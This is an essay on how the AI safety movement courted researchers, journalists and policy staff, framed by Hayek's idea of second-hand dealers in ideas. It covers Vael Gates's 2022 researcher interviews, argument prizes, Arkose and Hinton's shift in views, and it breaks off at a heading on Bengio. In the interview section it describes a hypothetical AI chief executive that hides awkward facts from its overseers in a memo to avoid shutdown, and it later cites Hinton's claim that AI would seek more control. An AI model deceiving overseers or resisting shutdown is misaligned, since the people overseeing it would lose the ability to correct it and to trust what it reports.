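# How AI safety has sought influence through researchers, journalists and policy staff

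## What a second-hand dealer in ideas is, and why AI safety aimed at intermediaries

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and above all how to keep very capable future systems under human control. Its central technical question is the alignment problem, or how to make a capable AI system pursue what its designers intend. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who think failure to solve these problems could be catastrophic, possibly causing human extinction, and who work to make such failure less likely.

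For most of its history, the movement sought to influence intermediaries, people whose judgement or reporting shapes what the public or officials believe. It put little effort into persuading the general public. The intermediaries included journalists, staff in government offices and think tanks, and machine-learning researchers, who build or study systems that learn from data. Seeking influence through experts, officials and institutions without a public campaign is usually called an inside game.

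In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek made what is still the best-known argument for seeking influence through intermediaries. He thought political change begins with "secondhand dealers in ideas", people who filter ideas and pass them on without having originated them or specialised in them, and that once these people are convinced, the public and the politicians follow. It is unclear how much of AI safety's history this describes, because some of the people the movement wanted to persuade were technical experts, who could examine the arguments themselves and change their minds on the evidence.

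### The movement and its funders

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the movement to two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, the Singularity Institute for AI, in 2000; it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 the staff turned to countering the risk from such a system because they had concluded it could do enormous harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that same year. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on ideas from both institutes and made the risk much better known.

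Few of these pioneers built AI systems, and Campos and Schiff note that only a minority at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research. Critics said the pioneers' concepts might not apply to real machines. The pioneers therefore had much to gain from the agreement of working machine-learning researchers.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, supplied many of the early funders and staff. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. The first money for AI safety came from a few private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, began an AI risk programme in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. By 2023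 it had granted $330 million in the field, for training young researchers, conferences, fellowships, academic work and several new organisations. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

Campos and Schiff cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, as an example of the risks a movement faces when it depends on a few rich people for funding.

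### Hayek's argument

Hayek wanted to explain why socialism, which he opposed, had gained so much ground. He accepted the common view that intellectuals cannot swing a vote when the public already disagrees with them, but argued that they have power over longer periods. His proof was socialism itself, which theorists constructed and which only intellectuals knew for a long time. It took them long efforts to persuade the working classes to adopt it as a programme. He added that the parties of the left had always directed their main effort at the intellectual elite, while conservative groups had tried to reach individual voters directly and had usually failed.

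Hayek was unhappy with the word "intellectual" because many of the people he meant would not strike anyone as learned. The role requires an ability to talk and write readily on a wide range of subjects, and a position or habits that expose a person to new ideas before his audience hears them. It does not require original thought or expertise, and Hayek remarked that its holder need not even be particularly intelligent. He listed journalists, teachers, ministers, lecturers, radio commentators, novelists, cartoonists and artists. He wrote that they may be masters at conveying ideas but are usually amateurs as to the substance.

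Scientists and doctors were on his list too. Through their reading they become "carriers of new ideas outside their own fields", and because they are experts in their own subject, people listen to them with respect on most others. Whether someone is a dealer therefore depends on the topic. An oncologist, for example, is a dealer when talking about monetary policy.

Much in the history of AI safety depends on who counts as an expert and who counts as a second-hand dealer in ideas. A researcher who has spent a career training neural networks knows far more about them than any reporter does, but it is less clear that this makes the researcher an expert on whether some future system would resist being switched off, or on what governments should do about it. Hayek defined experts narrowly. He thought that a scientist who takes charge of an institute or foundation, or a scholar who becomes an editor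 or promotes a cause, rapidly stops being an expert and starts to judge everything by fashionable general ideas. He offered no evidence for this, but if he was right, the directors and grant officers of the AI safety movement are also dealers, whatever their degrees.

A dealer can filter ideas because his employer hires him for knowledge the employer lacks, and so can direct his work only to a limited extent. Where he has discretion, he follows his own convictions, mostly in good faith, and slants everything he handles. Hayek thought this was how capitalist-owned newspapers came to push opinion towards socialism. He thought the same happened in government, where politicians of one persuasion may set the direction but intellectuals carry out the policy, and a decision on some detail often determines the net effect.

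The dealer knows too little about the particular question to weigh an idea on its merits, so he judges it by whether it agrees with his other views and with the picture of the world he regards as modern. This is why Hayek claimed that the power of ideas grows with their "generality, abstractness, and even vagueness". His main example was engineering. People had learned to organise the forces of nature according to a plan, and it seemed to follow that they could organise society in the same way. Hayek thought this conclusion was false, but admitted that nobody had yet refuted it properly.

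Intellectuals can also promote views that most experts do not hold. Hayek wrote that a majority of economists had probably never favoured socialism or protectionism, yet intellectuals had spread the views of a minority, mostly of doubtful standing in the profession. One of the few testable predictions of his theory is that when intellectuals spread an idea, the specialists who become famous for it will often not be the ones their peers respect.

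Hayek expected the process to be slow. He wrote that socialist ideals governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals for "many years" before they governed politics. By his dating, intellectuals in Germany had reached this stage towards the end of the nineteenth century, and those in England and France about the time of the First World War. The Labour Party's victory in Britain came some thirty years after that, in 1945, so "a generation" is a fair summary of his dates, though he never gave a figure himself. Teaching presumably explains part of the delay. Hayek thought that the most successful university teachers were likely to be socialists and that they attracted young followers. Those followers then need time to reach posts of their own.

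Hayek therefore advised free-market thinkers to work out a liberal utopia and leave the compromises to politicians. They could affect current decisions if they took care to seem practical and realistic, but the effort would keep them away from the long-run speculation that attracts intellectuals. AI safety's policy fellowships go directly against this advice. An outside body pays fellows' salaries while they work on current bills in a government office or think tank.

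The essay relies on historical argument and contains no measurements. Its boldest claim is that once the more active intellectuals are converted, the general acceptance of a belief is "almost automatic and irresistible". That goes well beyond what a single successful movement could establish.

### Four conditions

Four conditions follow from the essay, and one can hold each of them against a particular person or group.

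1. The person is not a specialist in the idea that he or she passes on. Expertise in a neighbouring subject does not settle the matter.
2. The person controls, at least in part, what reaches other people: which story a newspaper prints, say, or which expert a legislator hears.
3. The person judges the idea by its fit with a general outlook, and not by the evidence for it.
4. The influence works through slow change in opinion over years. A quick decision by someone already in office does not count.

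Job descriptions usually show whether someone meets the conditions on specialism and control. It is much harder to tell whether someone judges ideas by how well they fit a general outlook, because a person who weighs the evidence can reach the same view. The best sign is probably what changes a person's mind. If a new result in the field does so while the rest of the person's outlook stays the same, that person was not judging by fit.

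The idea that opinion changes slowly is part of Hayek's theory of political change more than of his definition of a dealer, and he held to it. In a passage from his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*, reproduced by DBx (2026) in *Quotation of the Day*, Hayek wrote that the opinion behind political decisions is "always the result of a slow evolution", and that new ideas spread from a few people to a majority "who know little of their origin".

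A reporter, a congressional aide and a famous scientist may all be intermediaries in the ordinary sense but meet different numbers of these conditions. Someone who controls what others hear, but who changed their mind after studying the question as a specialist, is not a second-hand dealer.

### Whether the funders followed Hayek

Effective altruists knew of the strategy. Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* presented the economists and activists who revived free-market ideas from the 1930s onwards as a model. It appeared on effective altruism's website, in late 2016 or soon after, and on the movement's main forum. Its central anecdote is about Antony Fisher, a decorated fighter pilot who read Hayek in *Reader's Digest* and went to ask him whether to enter politics. Hayek advised against it and told him to reach intellectuals such as teachers and writers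 first, because the politicians would follow. Fisher made money in chicken farming and used it to start the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank that many others later imitated.

Vaughan drew three main lessons from the neoliberals. They treated academic influence as their most important source of power, and sought university chairs and Nobel prizes. They offered a utopian vision. They also funded promising young thinkers when universities would not hire them. To spread ideas rather than develop them, the neoliberals concentrated on "second-hand traders" such as journalists, novelists and film-makers, and they kept their distance from political parties. Effective altruists, by contrast, were tempted to pursue money, recruits and attention.

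The article sensibly cautioned that successful movements rewrite their history and that tactics from the 1940s may not work now. The neoliberals were also lucky. They had an alternative ready in the 1970s, just when high inflation and high unemployment struck together, which was impossible according to the dominant economic theory. Their alliance with business may also have skewed their policies towards its interests.

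It is hard to tell how far the article changed anyone's behaviour. One reader of the forum copy wrote that it had "a large influence" on how they saw the strategy of community building. Another objected that Vaughan gave Hayek too much credit as an architect of neoliberalism, whose growth looked more like one of Hayek's own spontaneous orders than the result of his plan. Historians have similar doubts. *Mountain Views*, The Nation's review of Angus Burgin's book *The Great Persuasion*, reports that Burgin found Hayek and his early circle far from confident.

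A third reader of Vaughan asked whether neoliberalism might have succeeded because it was a more correct model of the world, rather than because of movement building. Someone replied with the case of the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevents infection. He left it to his students to write the idea up, his colleagues misunderstood it, and he died in disgrace. Another reader answered that handwashing still became standard some decades later, so perhaps the truth of an idea determines whether it is eventually accepted, and strategy determines how soon. AI safety raises a similar question, which the neoliberal example cannot settle because people still disagree about whether the neoliberals were right.

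There is better evidence for what funders intended. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined for Open Philanthropy how young fields had grown, choosing his cases partly for their similarity to AI risk research in mid-2016. He described Hayek's strategy of cultivating academics and intellectuals over decades, and called the rise of neoliberalism a victory for it. But he suggested that the biggest reason for the success may have been that neoliberal policies benefit big business and the wealthy, who are unusually well placed to spread such ideas. A movement without a constituency of that kind might gain much less from the same strategy.

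Neoliberalism was only one of Muehlhauser's cases, and the one he studied most closely was bioethics. American doctors had neglected the ethical questions that new treatments raised, and theologians and philosophers began working on them full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to these outsiders. Philanthropists and other early funders had spent perhaps $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In American law, the academic Henry Manne ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* also lists commissioned studies of conservative giving in higher education and of the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs.

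None of these documents shows a funder making an AI grant because of Hayek. They show that the largest funder had studied his strategy, doubted that it would transfer, and had several other models in which money also went to educated intermediaries. Its AI programme began the year before Muehlhauser's study came out. This evidence suggests that AI safety's funders knew their approach resembled Hayek's, but not that they were following him.

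### Reasons for the inside game

The movement's small size largely explains why it aimed at intermediaries, without any need for a theory of intellectuals. Campos and Schiff describe promising areas of research with no more than a few dozen people in them, and grantmakers who struggled to hire anyone with advanced machine-learning skills. A group that small could not canvass a country, but it could talk to a good share of the researchers in a field.

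AI safety also saw its subject as technical. Campaigners against climate change and for animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems that everyone could help with. AI safety presented itself mainly as a set of research problems, and Campos and Schiff observe that if progress depends on advanced computer science, there is not much room for the public. Machine-learning researchers therefore mattered both because officials and reporters would consult them and because they could do the research. Some of the effort to persuade them, including a 2022 competition for short arguments, was close to recruitment, which Hayek's theory does not cover.

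Muehlhauser's study of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology suggested a danger in going to the public too soon. Cryonics is the freezing of people in the hope of later revival, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. In both fields, early advocates courted popular media before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser stressed that he was very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. The warning was still relevant to anyone who wanted computer scientists to take AI risk seriously.

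Decisions about AI are also concentrated, because most research and development takes place in companies and only a handful of them lead the field. People in the movement knew the founders of these leading companies. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to Thiel, who became its first investor. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two researchers close to the movement, each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the dispute over that grant shows both the appeal of trying to influence companies from within and the problem with it. Campos and Schiff report that defenders of the grant argued that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that Open Philanthropy may have bought itself a say in how much OpenAI attended to safety. Critics held that the money helped speed up the technology the movement feared.

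Another reason for aiming at intermediaries was the fear that AI safety would become a partisan issue, though the evidence that this fear shaped early decisions is weaker. Vaughan had passed on the neoliberals' advice to stay out of party politics. In late 2024, a speaker at an effective altruism conference worried that the subject might become as polarised as Republicans and Democrats already were.

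Campos and Schiff argue that this choice had drawbacks, because a movement without broad support has few people to protest, call their representatives or give small sums, and friendship with the companies may make its organisations reluctant to fund anything hostile to them. They contrast it with the work of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner who ran advertisements and demonstrations against firms such as Revlon while talking regularly with their employees, and who used the public pressure to bargain with the firms. The AI safety movement talked with companies but put very little public pressure on them until after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when part of the movement turned to public campaigning.

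## The 2022 interviews and reading tests with machine-learning researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI, particularly the risks from advanced systems. The interviews, held some months before ChatGPT came out, are probably the fullest record of AI safety advocates arguing with such researchers one at a time. Two related efforts that year were a small test of which introductory texts researchers liked and a prize competition for short arguments. At the time, GPT-3 was the usual example of a capable language model, and a researcher could easily have no opinion about AI catastrophe.

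### How Gates ran the interviews

Gates drew 92 of the interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's archived website, and were generally more senior.

Gates emailed researchers drawn at random, offering money and not mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, so the sample was not random. It tilted towards sociable people who had time, wanted to talk about their work or wanted the payment. Of the 97 participants, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were PhD students. Their median age was about 30.

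The interviews had an academic purpose, but Gates also used them to try to change researchers' opinions. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar*, the announcement of a talk Gates gave on the results, presented the interviews as a way to learn how the developers of AI see its benefits and risks. In the same hour, Gates also made the case for worrying about those risks and answered objections. Gates sent reading material afterwards and later drew lessons for recruiting people to the field.

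Each call lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a rough script. Gates first asked whether and when AI would become general enough to replace all current human jobs, including chief executive, and loosely called such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gates then presented two arguments.

The first was the alignment problem. Gates described it as the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, someone might tell the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and this may still be hard when systems are much more capable.

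The second argument, about instrumental incentives, was that a system with almost any goal has reason to stop people from shutting it off or limiting it. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs approval from humans who want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out the awkward information. The system doesn't need to be given a survival instinct to act this way, since staying switched on helps with nearly any task.

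### What the researchers answered

Seventy-three of the 97 researchers said at some point that AGI would come. Among them, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range; some gave more than one answer. Another 21 said only that it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it. Some people changed their answer during the call. Of the 30 who said "never" at some point, nine also gave an estimate of when AGI might happen.

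The researchers split on the two arguments. Fifty-five accepted the alignment argument and 40 did not; 55 accepted the argument about instrumental incentives and 36 did not. The rest gave no usable answer. These figures are biased towards agreement, because the analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid. Fifty-eight of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument rejected it at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it.

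The most common objection to the alignment argument was that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI. Others replied that companies would test systems and add safeguards before release, that designers would not choose an objective with dangerous consequences, or that alignment need not be perfect. Some said that humans have alignment problems too, and thought this suggested a limit on how bad misalignment in machines could be. Researchers mostly responded to the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that nobody would design the loss function (the quantity a system learns to minimise) in a way that produced them, or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

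Several of these are predictions about how companies will behave, and a machine-learning degree is of only limited help in making them. Gates noticed that many researchers assumed someone else was dealing with the matter, such as the leading companies, the government or society in general.

Few of the researchers wanted to work on the problem themselves. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who declined had other priorities and skills, and some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. About three-quarters of the whole group had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

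### The reported effects and their limits

Near the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes. At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, mainly to ask permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed to publication. Gates also asked two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work.

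The follow-up's remarkably high reply rate of 95% rules out the possibility that only enthusiasts answered. But the question "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" did not specify which belief changed, by how much or in which direction. A researcher who came away more confident that worries about AI were mistaken could truthfully answer yes. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, against about 60% of the rest, perhaps because unconvinced people found the conversation more novel. The 51% who reported a lasting effect overall therefore cannot be treated as the share whom Gates persuaded.

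These results also all depend on what people told the interviewer. They had spent an hour with Gates, who had paid them, and they knew Gates would read their replies, so the polite answer was yes. People who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). This may mean that the change was real, or only that some people were agreeable both times.

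Selective questioning also affects the figure for changed minds. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated, and made it an explicit question only in later interviews. If everyone without a recorded answer had said no, the share would fall from 41% to about 25%. Gates also avoided asking people about doing alignment research if they had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come. One helper did most of the sorting of answers into categories and could see whose they were, and nobody systematically checked the sorting.

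The lack of a control group matters most for the follow-up. Anything a researcher read, or any new system released, between March and July could have changed their beliefs. To isolate the interviews' effect, Gates would have needed a second group, chosen at random from the same volunteers, who talked for an hour about something else and then answered the same questions.

Surprisingly, none of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research later reported taking any new action. The 12 people who did had all either declined such research or had no recorded answer about it. These numbers are small. Only 11 of the interested people answered the follow-up, and if they had acted at the same rate as those who had declined, only about three would have done anything new. Still, expressing interest at the end of a friendly conversation seems to have been a very poor predictor of later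 action.

The interviews are better evidence of what researchers thought and why they objected than of how well talking to them persuades them. They show that many researchers were willing to discuss the subject seriously for an hour, and that each of the two arguments was accepted, at least briefly, by more than half of those who agreed to talk.

### The reading test

Gates and Collin Burns then ran a pilot survey with authors chosen at random from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

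The researchers clearly preferred *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how larger AI systems come to behave in qualitatively new ways. A recorded talk by Gates about the interviews came next, along with an essay by Sam Bowman urging fellow language researchers to engage with safety. Pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell followed. An essay by Ajeya Cotra came second to last, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI systems came last. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists thought highly of both pieces.

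In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who did AI research. They disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on extinction or fear, and anything they found speculative. Gates and Burns concluded that the movement needed more short technical introductions written by and for machine-learning researchers, and more lists of problems those researchers could start on immediately.

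That conclusion may be right, but the test could not separate the effect of a text from the effect of its author's name. One commentator suggested swapping the authors' names, on the theory that readers find a claim deep when they respect the person making it but "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that status probably mattered. The same people also rated every text in a fixed order, so an earlier text could influence how they rated a later one.

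Other readers worried that the top-ranked texts had won by leaving out the difficult part. Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about extinction and barely mentioned alignment, while Cotra and Carlsmith, who were the most direct about catastrophe, came last. Since the survey measured how likeable, agreeable and informative a text was, an article on an unrelated subject could have come first. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and continue their career unaffected. Gates acknowledged that the data could not settle the matter, because she and Burns had not asked whether a text changed anyone's mind.

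The runner-up, a talk by Gates, is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Gates spent the first 23 minutes on recent progress, when researchers expect AGI, and the case for existential risk from a misaligned system, yet participants rated the talk at least as highly as six of the other texts. They may have rated it generously because they knew Gates was running the survey, though they readily criticised it in their notes. It also had the unusual advantage of reporting their own colleagues' views, including objections. So researchers would listen to talk of extinction at least when the speaker took their doubts seriously, but one talk is weak evidence for a general rule.

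Some readers saw nothing wrong with starting gently. One argued that an introduction that fits a person's existing views may get them thinking and make them more open to the harder arguments months later. Another found this alarming, because a technique for making people receptive works equally well for true and false conclusions. The first reader replied that he would welcome the same treatment from people who thought AI posed no such risk, and that directing someone's attention to a topic is more honest than pushing them to a conclusion all at once.

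### Prizes for short arguments

A similar quarrel had broken out that spring over prize money. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI safety matters, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. Entries could be paragraphs or "one-liners" of at most 25 words, and they did not have to be original. The organisers said they would judge them on effectiveness and soundness. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund.

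Many entrants reused well-known lines, such as Russell's "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which summarizes the argument about instrumental incentives. Others compared humanity to ants in the path of a building site. One entrant explained that he told stories because the politicians he knew had no interest in complicated facts.

Another entry claimed that most AI experts think advanced AI is much likelier than climate change to wipe out human life. A reader questioned this in an open comment thread. The entrant had taken the claim from a journalist's article, assuming she was summarising a study, but the article linked to a paper that seemed only to summarise various risks. Two people had repeated the claim without showing where it came from, a small example of the process Hayek described. Someone who read the claim in a briefing would not have had the comment thread to alert them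 to the problem.

The sharpest critic called the project "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for convincing arguments whether or not they were true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. He added that it might still be worth doing, and that he wanted such projects to carry some stigma so that people would not do them lightly. Moderators removed the announcement from the forum's front page under a standing rule that front-page posts should explain rather than persuade.

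The organisers replied that they would reject misleading entries and were looking for sound arguments that were also effective. Readers proposed giving half the money to arguments against the worry about AI, or rewarding refutations of the entries. One suggested testing whether people could state the AI safety view accurately after reading an entry, rather than whether they had come to believe it. An opponent of splitting the prize objected that the two sides would cancel each other out. A defender of the competition answered the critic most directly, saying that its aim was to spread a truth rather than find one, so a debate was irrelevant.

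That defence works only if the conclusion was settled, and in the spring of 2022 it was not. Researchers were one of the three target audiences, and Gates had just found in interviews that they were divided over the basic arguments. Policymakers might reasonably have wanted to know about that division. The ban on misleading entries helped less than it seemed to, because a collection of true statements can still mislead if they were all chosen to push readers in one direction. The critic's objection seems to me stronger than the reply, although it is weaker against material openly labelled as advocacy.

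The organisers received more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers helped select the best tenth, staff checked the facts, and the Center for AI Safety published the resulting arguments in August 2022 for others to use. The organisers had planned to test the arguments on each audience, but said they did not have enough data to rank the 80 or so winners.

Alongside the results, the Center announced a second competition, with $20,000 in prizes of $2,000 each for longer explanations that someone new to the subject could follow. The Center hoped that more public discussion would shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without looking extreme. It refused to reward work it believed false or misleading. Entries had to draw on several sources and digest existing research, so the complaint about slogans applies much less to this competition. After FTX collapsed,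 the Center continued the bounty with money from elsewhere.

### Arkose

Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to mid-career machine-learning professionals such as professors and research engineers. The conversations were no longer presented as a study of opinion. Arkose, which Victoria Brook later directed, aimed to get experienced people into technical AI safety research.

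Most of the calls came from emails to authors at the same three conferences. By Arkose's own assessment, 46% of the people it reached this way had known nothing of AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. The caller explained why one might worry about large-scale risks, then discussed safety research close to the person's own work and ways to get involved. With academics, it often helped to stress that AI safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and grants to apply for. This fits what the 2022 interviewees had asked for, and shows how far the outreach had shifted from winning an argument to offering a career.

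Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 professionals, of whom only 52% filled in the feedback form. Arkose reported that 78% of these respondents said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or two-fifths of everyone who took a call. They filled in the form straight after the call, so the weaknesses of self-report apply here even more than to Gates's follow-up. Arkose sent another form after six months and reported that people had taken a variety of concrete steps by then.

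Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. In its last public appeal, it had asked for at least $200,000, which together with its remaining money would have paid for a year of work and 300 to 800 more calls. Several funders had told it that it came close to their standard but didn't meet it. Arkose had received little feedback from funders, and often none, but guessed that they feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off the subject. Gates had left by the time it closed and, according to the profile *Vael Gates*, went on to run the content of events at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

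### Whether these researchers were second-hand dealers

The interviewees fall between specialists and outsiders on Hayek's condition about specialism. They were specialists in machine learning, but most had never heard of alignment, so they were closer to well-equipped outsiders on the question Gates asked them. They could judge whether a loss function would behave as described, but they had no special knowledge of whether companies would test their products properly.

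The description fits the researchers least well in terms of control over what others hear. A few taught or ran laboratories, and a reporter might have called some of them for comment, but the largest group was PhD students. Gates and Arkose mostly treated researchers as possible recruits, who didn't need an audience.

It is less clear how the researchers judged the arguments. Those who asked for examples in current systems wanted the kind of evidence that ought to persuade a specialist. Responses also varied by field: 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems to pursue a numerical reward, did not accept the alignment argument, against 57% in computer vision. Reinforcement learning offers more direct experience of systems that pursue the wrong thing, which may explain the gap, though each group had fewer than 20 people. On the other hand, Gates found that the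 belief that AGI will never come often reflected a different worldview, and the readers who marked down philosophers and foundation staff may have been judging the speaker rather than the argument. Both responses look more like those of Hayek's dealer, who judges an idea by how well it fits his outlook.

His theory also predicts that the experts who spread a fashionable idea will often lack standing among their peers. The interviews offer weak evidence of the opposite. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have stronger citation records. But Gates's team compared many pairs of variables, so some correlations of this size would occur by chance, and researchers who agree with an idea in an interview don't necessarily spread it.

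A follow-up after five months cannot measure the slow change of opinion that Hayek described. Some people who were PhD students in 2022 will become professors or lab heads, and will then decide much more of what others hear about AI.

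## What changed the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022 wanted to see the danger in current systems before they would work on it. In the first half of 2023, two of the most respected scientists in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, said that current systems had alarmed them and that they now thought machines might match or surpass people within about 20 years. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel prize of computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta. All three had spent decades on neural networks, webs of simulated neurons that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. LeCun had seen the same systems but thought the fears were unfounded.

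Hinton and Bengio may have changed their minds because new systems exceeded their expectations. They may also have begun to take seriously some arguments they had known for years, or people in AI safety may have persuaded them. The cause matters for Hayek's theory, because a scientist who changes his mind over a surprising result in his own field is not acting as a second-hand dealer in ideas. Nearly all the evidence comes from what the two men said in interviews and essays, mostly within a year of changing their minds. These accounts are better evidence than a memoir, but people tidy up their stories even over a few months.

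### Hinton

Hinton accepted part of the case for worrying about AI long before 2023. In 2015 he told a New Yorker reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, according to the New Statesman, which interviewed him in May 2023. He also guessed in 2015 that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. AI safety advocates were already citing him as a respectable name. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to a critic who thought people worried about AI looked like cranks, lists him among ten researchers as evidence that they did not.

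In 2023, Hinton changed his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. ChatGPT could explain to him why a joke was funny and could solve his brain-teasers. He told Toronto Life for its December profile of him, *Rage Against the Machine*, that this was far more reasoning than anyone had expected a few years earlier.

Hinton also had a technical reason, which came from his research into AI that used less electricity. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while by one estimate ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour a day, so he tried a way of learning closer to the brain's. His brain-like system used less power, but it was less capable and passed on its knowledge slowly, as a human teacher does. He had expected the brain to stay ahead for the foreseeable future, but he now thought the digital method was better.

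Hinton argues that because an ordinary neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, the strengths of its connections, any suitable computer can run an exact copy. Thousands of copies can each study different material and pool the resulting changes to their connections, so that every copy learns what all of them studied. Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it (Fortune, 2023). Brains can't do this, because one person's connection strengths are of no use in another person's head. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, transmitting a single bit for each of a trillion connections would take roughly 800 years.

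Hinton supported this by comparing chatbots with the human brain. In an exchange with the broadcaster Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship reproduced, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge. He inferred that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. This argument is weaker than the one about copying, because chatbots train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their wide knowledge shows that they store facts compactly, but not that they learn more from each page.

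Neither point shows that a machine would try to take control. For that, Hinton relied on the argument about instrumental incentives, which Gates had put to researchers the year before. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, quoted Hinton calling "get more control" a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. Hinton concluded from the new evidence that very capable machines might come soon, but his reason to fear them was an argument older than ChatGPT, which none of the results he described in 2023 tested.

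Hinton's only well-documented contact with someone working on AI safety was with Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague who was also working for the AI company Anthropic by the end of 2023. Hinton emailed him in February of that year, and Grosse told the New Statesman that Hinton already saw a good chance of AI ending humanity within 20 years when he wrote the email. Hinton says the conversation that followed encouraged him to leave Google and speak out, which he did that spring. Grosse therefore seems to have influenced Hinton's decision to act on his belief rather than the belief itself, although earlier conversations may have gone unrecorded. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, after the email, so that model cannot have started Hinton's alarm, though unreleased models at Google might have contributed to it.

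Hinton tends to describe a sudden reversal. According to Fortune (2023), he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him telling CNN that he was just a scientist who suddenly realised machines were getting smarter than people. He told Toronto Life that he had held the old view for 50 years. But he told the New Statesman that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain and was surprised only by the speed, which fits his 2015 remarks better. Hinton did change his mind about timing, and probably about whether digital machines learn better than brains, but he had not been sceptical about the whole idea of losing control of AI.

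### Bengio

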